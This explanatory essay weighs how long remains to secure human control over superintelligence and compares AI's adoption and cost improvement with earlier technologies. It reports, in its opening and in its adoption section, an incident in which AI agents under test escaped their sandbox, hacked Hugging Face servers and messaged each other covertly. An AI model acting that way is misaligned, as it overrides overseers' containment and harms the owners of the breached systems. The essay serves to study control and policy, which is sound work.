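# The time left to secure human control before superintelligence, and whether AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies

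## The argument and its premises

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to build systems that can do any mental work a person can do, and then to build superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many researchers, company heads and politicians think people must secure control over superintelligence before it exists. They also say that little time remains, because AI is advancing faster than any earlier technology.

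In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, was asked how long lawmakers had to act on AI. He answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." Senator Bernie Sanders had convened a private briefing on AI for senators of both parties on 16 September, and The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* named Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra in advance as speakers. NDTV Profit (2026), which took the quotation from NBC News, also gives Hinton's reasons. He says researchers used to expect superintelligence in 30 or 50 years, then in 10 or 20, and many now expect it in a few. He also says AI has begun to design better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he expects it to get out of control unless people slow it down.

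Hinton had in mind a recent incident that he called a "little Chernobyl". In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They reached the internet, broke into dozens of servers at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and passed information to one another through an improvised messaging system, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint.

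Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, made a similar claim on 22 November. In a post on X that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length, he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will have great consequences for the world that follows. An Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports Wang's argument that AI research demands much less intellect than that proof, so AI should soon be able to automate that research. But Wang himself lists experimentation among the things AI still lacks, which weakens his inference, because experiments take computers and time however clever the experimenter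 is.

Wang's post is also vaguer than Hinton's answer. Wang gives no date after which control becomes impossible, and he asks companies to leave the "default path" without describing another one. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang didn't propose that Meta slow down or that the government make it do so. In a follow-up post, Wang pointed to Meta's decision to delay the launch of its Muse model by months. He also cited Mark Zuckerberg's call for all AI companies to use most of their computing power for customers rather than self-improvement.

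Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, used this reasoning before either statement. In 2023 he told US senators that human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away. He said five years would be "really worrisome" because people would need longer than that to prepare, according to testimony quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. More than three of those five years have now passed.

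### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did.
2. At some level of AI capability, people can no longer add control afterwards.
3. The safeguards that would preserve control take time to develop, test and put in place.
4. At its present pace, AI will reach that level before the safeguards are ready.
5. Therefore safety work must start or speed up now, or AI development must slow down.

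The level in premise 2 is a capability threshold, the level of AI ability by which a given safeguard must be working. The time in premise 3 is the safeguard's lead time. The window is the time left to put the safeguard in place before AI crosses the threshold. Strictly, there are many windows, because a defence against AI-assisted hacking has to work at a lower level of ability than a defence against AI that redesigns itself. Companies already plan in these terms. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires further safeguards as its models reach specified levels, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains.

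Human control means people's lasting ability to correct, restrict or shut down AI systems and to decide how to use them. It must be lasting because the problem, as Russell (2023) put it to the Senate in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, is how people can keep power "forever" over entities that will become more powerful than they are. One successful shutdown does not solve that problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by the congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would make developers keep the technical means to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. That covers only the first half of the definition, because a society could keep a working off switch and still leave every important decision to machines, which is roughly what Wang means by a "handover". The definition also does not specify which people hold control. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence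 is coming, sees the danger in the people who own the technology. A small group in full command of AI would meet this definition of human control and still be the kind of danger she fears.

Definitions of superintelligence vary a little. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Confusing superintelligence with AI that only matches people is a bigger problem. Mint presents Hinton's shrinking forecasts as forecasts of general intelligence, though his quoted words are about superintelligence. The two could arrive years apart, or very close together if AI improves itself quickly. The point at which humans lose control may not coincide with either.

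Prescod-Weinstein's objection undercuts premise 2, since a threshold that AI never reaches imposes no deadline. Those who accept the premise mostly reason that an AI capable of resisting correction would also resist a late attempt to make it correctable. They disagree most sharply about premise 3, in particular about how long the lead time is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), treats the risk of losing control of a model as something developers can change, depending on how carefully they train the model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks this is far too hopeful. In *Reacting to Dario's "We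 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (make it reliably pursue what people intend), even with AI helping in the research. If Lifland is right about the lead time, premise 4 follows from almost any forecast of a near threshold, but if a year or two is enough, premise 4 depends on the details of the forecast.

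The conclusion that AI must slow down also depends on two premises outside the list, that slowing down is possible and that it is worth the harm it would do. Amodei rejects a stop on both counts. He thinks that authoritarian states would build the technology first, and that delay also harms people, since his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. Lifland sees the same rivalry as a reason to pause. Because the United States leads China by much less than the time that safety work needs, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in a bill they announced on 3 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders,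 Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Hinton's position is less clear. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that he told reporters "we need to slow down" but also said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel and not like its brakes.

### The inequality behind the argument

Premises 3 and 4 amount to a comparison of two lengths of time. Write W for the window and L for the lead time that remains. People can have the safeguard ready in time only if

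W > L.

The difference, W − L, is the slack: how long people can wait before they begin.

Suppose that AI will cross a threshold in three years, and that the safeguard needs two years of research, one of testing and one to put in place. Then W is 3, L is 4, and the slack is minus one year, so work that starts today finishes a year too late. Running the testing alongside the research might bring L down to three years, which would still leave no slack. Halving the pace of AI would stretch W to six years and leave two years of slack, provided the safety work did not slow down too, as it might if researchers need newer models to do it. If AI instead doubles its pace after the first year, the remaining two years' worth of progress takes one year, and the window shrinks from three years to two. The warnings emphasize recursive self-improvement because it could speed up AI in this way.

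Hinton's "maybe a year" has two possible readings, and his quoted remarks fit both. If the threshold is superintelligence itself and lies a few years off, Congress has a year to begin, because laws and safeguards will take up the remaining time. If the threshold is runaway self-improvement, which he thinks has already started, everything must be finished within the year. A law passed in the eleventh month would be in time on the first reading but almost certainly too late on the second, since companies would have only a month to comply.

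### How developers make a frontier model

Estimates of the time left to secure human control depend on what drives AI progress, and therefore on how companies make frontier models, which are among the most capable models at a given date. A frontier model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Its abilities come from training rather than hand-written rules. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text, or token, across trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. The training compute, or number of arithmetic operations this takes, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

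Later training makes this text predictor useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers and adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. They also give it many tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming problems, and reinforce whatever led to success. They can then improve the finished model's performance without changing its parameters by giving it tools and letting it compute for longer before it answers.

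AI capabilities can rise because developers use more compute, better data or better methods. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields. If a company triples its training compute while its methods become twice as efficient, the resulting model will be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on six times the original compute.

Because a model's abilities come out of training, developers discover them largely by testing the model afterwards, and may learn that it has crossed a threshold only once it has. A model can also be dangerous before its release, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face were while under test. Elon Musk, responding to Amodei's call for a slower pace, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help prevent misuse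 by customers, but it would not add to the time left to secure human control, because that time can run out before a model is released.

### What "faster" can mean

The first premise is ambiguous, because people call a technology fast for at least three reasons. They may mean that many people adopt it soon after it appears, that its performance rises or its cost falls quickly, or that the resources going into it, such as money, chips and electricity, grow quickly. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) contrasts superintelligence with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people live. His comparison is about the spread of a technology and its effects. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* mentions the $20 billion that Musk's company xAI raised in one funding round, which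 concerns resources. A single sentence often mixes two of these meanings. For example, Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Writing most of the code at these companies reflects adoption as well as ability.

Only improvement in performance moves AI directly towards a capability threshold. Growth in resources matters because it drives much of that improvement, and a shortage of money or electricity could slow AI down and leave more time to secure human control. Adoption matters more after the threshold is reached, since a government will find it hard to withdraw a system that hospitals and banks have come to depend on.

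Premises 2 to 4 support the conclusion without premise 1, the comparison with earlier technologies. The conclusion depends on AI's speed relative to safety work and to the institutions that must act on it. People could run out of time even if AI improved no faster than aircraft once did, if the safeguards took fifty years, and they would have enough time even with record-breaking AI progress if the safeguards took a week. Amodei's comparison of political institutions to Treebeard, in the same essay, fits this point better than any comparison with electricity. Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, needs a whole day to say hello to another tree while an army cuts down his forest.

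Earlier technologies still offer evidence about which methods of regulation work. Governments have often let a technology spread, waited for accidents and then written rules. This works when the accidents are survivable and the technology is still recognizable by the time the rules are in place. Medicines are a precedent for putting safety first, since the US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence of safety before a drug goes on sale. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that this comparison had resonated with the senators at the September briefing. But a drug stays the same molecule through years of trials, while an AI company may replace its model several times before a trial of that length could finish.

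## How quickly people have taken up AI compared with earlier technologies

People who say that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology usually point to how many people use it, and say it has spread faster than the telephone, electricity, the personal computer or the internet. TechRadar's *We're all on AI time now* takes its evidence from a 340-page presentation by the investor Mary Meeker, who calls the pace of change "unprecedented". Google took nine years to reach 365 billion searches a year, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT took two. But Google started in the 1990s, when most of its future users had no internet connection, while ChatGPT's users were already online.

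### The race to 100 million users

The best-known figure comes from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, who estimated in a note published on 1 February 2023 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly active users in January, two months after its launch (Inquirer Business, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). TikTok had taken nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years (Wodecki, *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, 2023). The analysts said only that they could not recall a faster rise "in a consumer internet app", but popular charts have since plotted ChatGPT alongside the telephone and the power grid.

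The figure is an estimate from web traffic, which UBS took from the analytics firm Similarweb. Wodecki gives it as 123 million and calls these people "active users" in one sentence and "unique visitors" in another. Unique visitors include people who opened the site once in January and never came back. Some of the early interest was curiosity, and traffic to the site fell by 9.7% in June 2023, according to Similarweb estimates that Fortune (2023) reported. Although the early figure is uncertain, the growth was real. The fall in traffic was temporary, and Sensor Tower, another analytics firm, estimates that ChatGPT's app passed a billion monthly users in May 2026.

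Comparisons with older technologies also depend on the starting date. For electricity it is usually 1882, when Thomas Edison's first power station began to supply part of Manhattan. It then took about three decades for 10% of US households to get a connection, and about forty years for a third to get one, according to the *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025) by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies. The count for ChatGPT starts with the release of a finished product that anyone with a browser could open, so a comparable count for electricity would start when most houses already had wires.

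Price also affects how quickly a technology spreads. Households had to pay for wiring to get electricity, and PC buyers had to pay for an expensive machine, but people can use ChatGPT for free on devices they already own. Researchers led by Mark Egan at Harvard Business School examined the card payments of 174 million US consumers and found that only 2.9% paid for at least one major generative AI service in April 2026, according to UA.News' *Робоча стаття Гарварду*. The card data exclude subscriptions that employers buy. The researchers also estimate that a 10% price rise would cut demand for the paid services by 46%. With demand this sensitive to price, ChatGPT would have spread much more slowly if it had cost as much as a PC did in 1981.

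### The PC and the internet at the same age

A fairer comparison measures each technology at the same age and asks the same population the same question. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) did this for the United States in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online in August and November 2024 and weighted the more than 10,000 responses to match the population. Their benchmark for the PC was the US government's Current Population Survey, which had asked workers since 1984 whether they used a computer for their job. They asked almost the same question about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. A second survey with a different panel of respondents gave nearly identical results.

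The comparison dates each technology from its first mass-market product, taken to be the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, 39.6% of respondents used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the PC 20% after three. Most of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, where 34% used generative AI but only 5% had used a PC. Use at work was almost equal, at 27% for AI after two years and 25% for the PC after three.

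This result also depends on the starting dates, which the economists say in a footnote they chose partly by asking ChatGPT. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular home computers went on sale, would make the PC look even slower. Counting AI from 2020, when OpenAI began selling developers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, would instead nearly eliminate AI's lead over the internet in 2024. The 39.6% would then be a four-year figure, and the internet was at about 36% in its fourth year, assuming it rose in a straight line from 20% in its second year to 60% in its seventh.

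The version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* published in the journal *Management Science* revises its estimate of use in late 2024 to 45%, and changes its conclusion about adoption at work from "as fast as" the PC to "faster than" it. By May 2026, 62% of adults used generative AI and 45% of workers used it for their jobs, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the survey team. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, use of generative AI was slightly above the level the internet reached in its seventh year. If we count from 2020 instead, generative AI would still be ahead, though not by much.

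Growth in the use of generative AI at work appears steady rather than explosive. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), a quarterly series, shows that the adoption rate slipped from 33% to 31% in late 2024 and then rose by roughly two or three percentage points every quarter.

### The record across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags. AI should therefore have spread faster than electricity even if there were nothing special about it. AI would be exceptional only if it had spread faster than this trend predicts, which a chart running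 from electricity to ChatGPT cannot show.

Comin and Hobijn's measure also separates a technology's arrival in a country from the number of people there who use it. Generative AI arrived in much of the world almost at once, because a website needs no local factory or grid, but its use is far less even. Mingas (2026) reports data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that more than a third of individuals used generative AI tools in 2025. The share was about three-quarters among students and 12.5% among retired and other inactive people. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe, and between European countries. Workers' age and education, the mix of firms, and whether employers encourage their staff to use AI explain part of these differences. The American curve is therefore a poor guide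 to how quickly people elsewhere adopt AI.

### Users and hours

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject counting users as a way to measure adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and organizations change their habits slowly, so new methods take decades to spread through an economy. They point out that the comparison with the PC leaves out the PC's price and the hours people spend with each technology. A count of users gives equal weight to a typist who worked at a computer all day in 1984 and an accountant who asks a chatbot to reword an email. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, by some measures, generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC.

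Survey data support the view that use is light. Bick and colleagues estimated that in late 2024 people were using generative AI during only 1 to 5% of US work hours. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives later figures from the same survey. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. The share of work hours in which they used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the time they thought they had saved rose from 1.6% of work hours to 2.2%. AI-assisted hours per weekly user grew by only about a tenth, so most of the increase in assisted hours came from new users.

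Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that people used early PCs for more hours than they now use AI is plausible for office workers, but these surveys lack the data to test it. The 1984 questions that the economists copied covered only whether people used a computer, not for how long.

AI use is also far from universal within occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers, showing them the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asking which ones they performed and which they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but no task had more than 70% of the people who perform it using AI for it. The paper calls this "widespread but shallow". Some of the gaps have little to do with what AI can do. Predictions of which jobs AI can help with imply that 61% of medical secretaries and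 administrative assistants should use it, but 16.8% do. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth column points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors as obstacles to using AI in such work. Adoption can therefore lag well behind capability, so low usage is only weak evidence that AI lacks the ability to help.

### What businesses report

Figures for businesses vary even more, mainly because the surveys count different things. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reported in December that 25% of business establishments used AI, according to Goldman Sachs's latest reading of the US Census Bureau's survey. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes went from around 12% in September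 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, but Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the two figures are not comparable. The later rise to about 40% by October 2026 is better evidence of growth, since the wording stayed the same.

After an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", the Bureau changed its question again to use the new name. The share of businesses that did not know whether they used the technology then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

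More than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses data from the payments company Ramp. That is twice the Census figure, even though Ramp's figure excludes free tools and AI built into other software. The difference is most likely because Ramp's customers are not typical businesses.

Surveys of employees give higher figures than the Census too. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in August that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Part of the difference arises because the Census counts a shop with three employees the same as a bank with thousands, and small firms use AI less. Some employees also use AI that their employer has not officially adopted.

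Effects on profit and productivity lag further behind. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI somewhere, but only 37% attributed any of its operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that nine in ten of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over the past three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

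| Measure | Share | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 62% | May | Washington Center for Equitable Growth |
| US employees who use AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% | August | Gallup |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | August | Gallup |
| US work hours in which workers use generative AI | 6.3% | Second quarter | FRED Blog |
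| US business establishments using AI | 25% | Reported in December | IBTimes UK |
| Survey respondents whose organization owes any operating profit to AI | 37% | May–June | Tinkoff and colleagues |

### Adoption and the window

People can cite the first row of the table to argue that AI has spread at record speed, or the fourth to argue that little has changed, but neither row is much help in estimating the time left before AI crosses a capability threshold. A model can be dangerous while its developer is still its only user, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face were, and usage surveys would not show this.

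Adoption by AI researchers could shorten the time left to secure human control by speeding up AI development. Computer and information research scientists have the highest usage rate of any occupation in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth column, at 87.3%, but there are too few of them to noticeably change a national average. Adoption in the rest of the economy affects the time left mostly through customer revenue, which helps pay for the computers that train the next model.

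Slow or shallow adoption helps with some safeguards. If a product causes harm through ordinary use, gradual uptake gives regulators time to notice and respond, which Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring. Shallow use also makes a system easier to withdraw. AI assists in 6.3% of work hours, so most workplaces could cope if a government suspended a model. At the growth rate since 2024, that share would double in a little under three years.

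## How quickly AI improves compared with earlier technologies

A technology can spread quickly without improving much. Economists and engineers usually measure improvement by how much performance a dollar buys, such as bits of memory or watts of solar capacity. By this measure, AI is improving faster than any earlier technology with a good price record. But popular comparisons overstate the margin, and some of the most quoted figures for AI's progress measure spending instead of improvement.

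### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it as

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt),

where p(t) is the cost after t years and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost falls. For solar modules μ is about −0.10, so each year's cost is e^(−0.10), or about 90%, of the year before.

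People often quote doubling times instead of annual growth rates. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, so one that doubles every two years grows 41% a year, and one that doubles every six months quadruples each year.

The engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aircraft in 1936. In Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

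p(x) = p(1) × x^(−w),

where x is cumulative production and w is a constant for each technology. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, whether it takes one year or ten.

The two laws differ on whether investing less would slow a technology's improvement. Under Moore's law, the technology improves with time, whatever anyone spends, while under Wright's law it improves as more of it is produced, so slower production means slower improvement. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested these and other formulas on 62 technologies by making forecasts from the data available at past dates and comparing them with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only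 a slight advantage for Wright's law.

Wright's law and Moore's law perform so similarly because cumulative production has itself grown exponentially for almost every technology in the data. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's formula x^(−w) becomes e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with μ = −wg. The historical record therefore can't show whether time or effort drives progress. AI data have the same weakness, because companies have increased their spending throughout the period of rapid improvement.

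### How fast other technologies improved

Most technologies improve slowly. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, choosing whatever had usable data, and found no statistically significant improvement in 13. Coal costs about what it did in 1890 after adjusting for inflation, and nuclear electricity became more expensive. Transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing were the only five that improved faster than polyester fibre, whose cost fell by about 11% a year.

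MIT researchers Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee extended the comparison in 2021 to 1,757 technology domains, which cover 97% of the US patent system. Few domains have long performance records, so the researchers predicted each domain's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the network of patent citations. The predictions range from 2% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 216% for a class of information-exchange systems, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. Most of the domains that improve faster than Moore's law are based on software and algorithms.

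A rate of 216% a year is slightly more than a threefold improvement each year, about as fast as several of the estimates for AI below. But this rate is a prediction, and predictions are hardest to check for software. Singh says researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software improvement over long periods.

### Sudden jumps

A steady yearly rate can also hide abrupt leaps. The research project AI Impacts looked for these by extending each technology's past trend and measuring how many years early new records arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years' progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

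AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends and found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of them. Ten events clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. The largest jumps include the first nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive and were about 7,000 years ahead of trend, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which was about 2,000 years ahead. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are rarer in technology generally.

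The study looked at two AI trends and found no sudden jump in either equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. One trend was the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, won a competition in 2012. The image recognition evidence is weak because it includes only two years of earlier competition results.

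Some of the historical jumps came from gradual progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes became steadily faster after 1903 but could not cross the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When two pilots flew across in 1919, the record speed for a crossing roughly quadrupled at once. Grace thinks someone watching the trends in rocket speed could have predicted a similar jump from intercontinental missiles. If a dangerous task needs several abilities and one develops later than the others, AI could also become able to do the task suddenly, with no visible break in the underlying trend.

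### Compute and spending

The steepest growth figures for AI are for inputs. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training, another input, is growing 3.5-fold a year.

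Chips are improving much more slowly. Their performance per dollar, which measures the chip industry's output and is an input to AI, has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Multiplying the 3.5-fold growth in cost by the 1.49-fold growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the observed growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better chips for a quarter. These shares are rough because the estimates cover different years. If companies stopped increasing their spending, training compute would grow by about 49% a year, only slightly faster than Moore's original 41%.

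### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency, or capability per unit of compute, is an output and is much harder to estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 230 models and concluded that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated from newer models that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Their estimate depends heavily on which family of models they use to work out how much extra compute improves ability, and plausible values range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

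Researchers also dispute where the gains came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. With other researchers' estimates for improvements the team could not test, the total was still below a factor of 100, far short of 22,000.

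They found most of the missing efficiency by training larger models. An older network design called the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute that developers were using in 2023 gives a saving of about 350-fold, which brings the total efficiency gain to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. The 2024 study had attributed only about a fifth of the gains to the transformer, though it warned that this might be too low.

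If the newer account is right, companies need more and more compute to benefit from better algorithms. In training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, tiny by current standards, algorithms improved perhaps twentyfold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law implies. But Gundlach and Fogelson's team trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated far beyond that size. They also left out methods introduced since 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind models that reason at length before answering. Their result supports the claim that efficiency depends on scale more strongly than it supports any estimate of the current rate of progress.

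### The price of a fixed result

The price of reaching a fixed level of performance is a measure of output, and it is the closest AI equivalent to the price of a watt of solar capacity. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

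Cheaper chips and competition between sellers explain part of this fall. To isolate the effect of better methods, the researchers looked only at open models, which any company can host and sell, and divided out hardware improvements. That left a gain of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold for this figure on graduate-level science questions.

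Other price estimates differ widely because they hold different things fixed. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on PhD-level science questions fell fortyfold a year. Across the tests and performance levels it examined, the yearly fall ranged from ninefold to 900-fold, and the steepest falls were too recent to show whether they would last. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) tracked the price per token without holding performance fixed. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, while flagship models showed no clear trend. These token prices understate improvement because current economy models are better than their predecessors. Estimates based on test scores may overstate improvement if developers train their models on similar questions.

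The table compares how fast the price of a fixed AI result and the costs of older technologies have fallen. The third column shows how long a thousandfold fall would take at each rate.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Years to a thousandfold fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 10% | 69 | Farmer and Lafond |
| AI chips, for fixed performance | 33% | 17 | Epoch AI |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 15 | Farmer and Lafond |
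| Transistors | 39% | 14 | Farmer and Lafond |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 8 | Farmer and Lafond |
| Fixed AI test result, better methods only | 67% | 6 | *The Price of Progress* |
| Fixed AI test result, full price | 80–90% | 3–4 | *The Price of Progress* |

AI prices fell much faster than the costs of the earlier technologies. The full price is the fair figure to compare, since the costs of DNA sequencing and transistors also reflect better equipment. However, the table compares a few years of AI prices with averages over 13 years for DNA sequencing and more than 30 for solar modules and transistors. DNA sequencing was the fastest of the earlier technologies, but its cost fell very unevenly. In a year one standard deviation better than its average, it would have fallen more than fivefold, which is within the range for AI. AI's rate looks less exceptional compared with DNA sequencing's best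 years, and it may not last for 13 years.

These prices are also for abilities that AI already has. While old results get cheaper, the price of running frontier models on the tests is rising threefold to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Falling prices are therefore a better guide to how soon other people can afford a dangerous ability than to when the first company will reach it. A task that costs $1 million in computing when AI first manages it would cost $100,000 to $200,000 a year later and $10,000 to $40,000 the year after that.

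### Why the unit matters

Whether progress looks steady or slowing can depend on the unit used to measure it. In an example the OECD uses, US corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre per year between 1980 and 2008, but the percentage growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% a year because the same gain was being added to a larger yield. Farmer and Lafond call the search for units that keep their meaning over time a "ubiquitous problem". The problem is greater for televisions, which change from decade to decade, than for electricity, because a kilowatt-hour is always the same product.

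AI abilities have no unit as stable as the kilowatt-hour, so how fast they appear to improve depends on the measure used. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. It has an even chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. If its success rate per step rises to 99%, it has an even chance at about 69 steps. The same improvement is a rise of four percentage points in success rate per step and a fivefold increase in the length of task the agent has an even chance of completing. Transistors on a chip can be counted directly, but a model that completes tasks twice as long is not twice as capable in any general sense.

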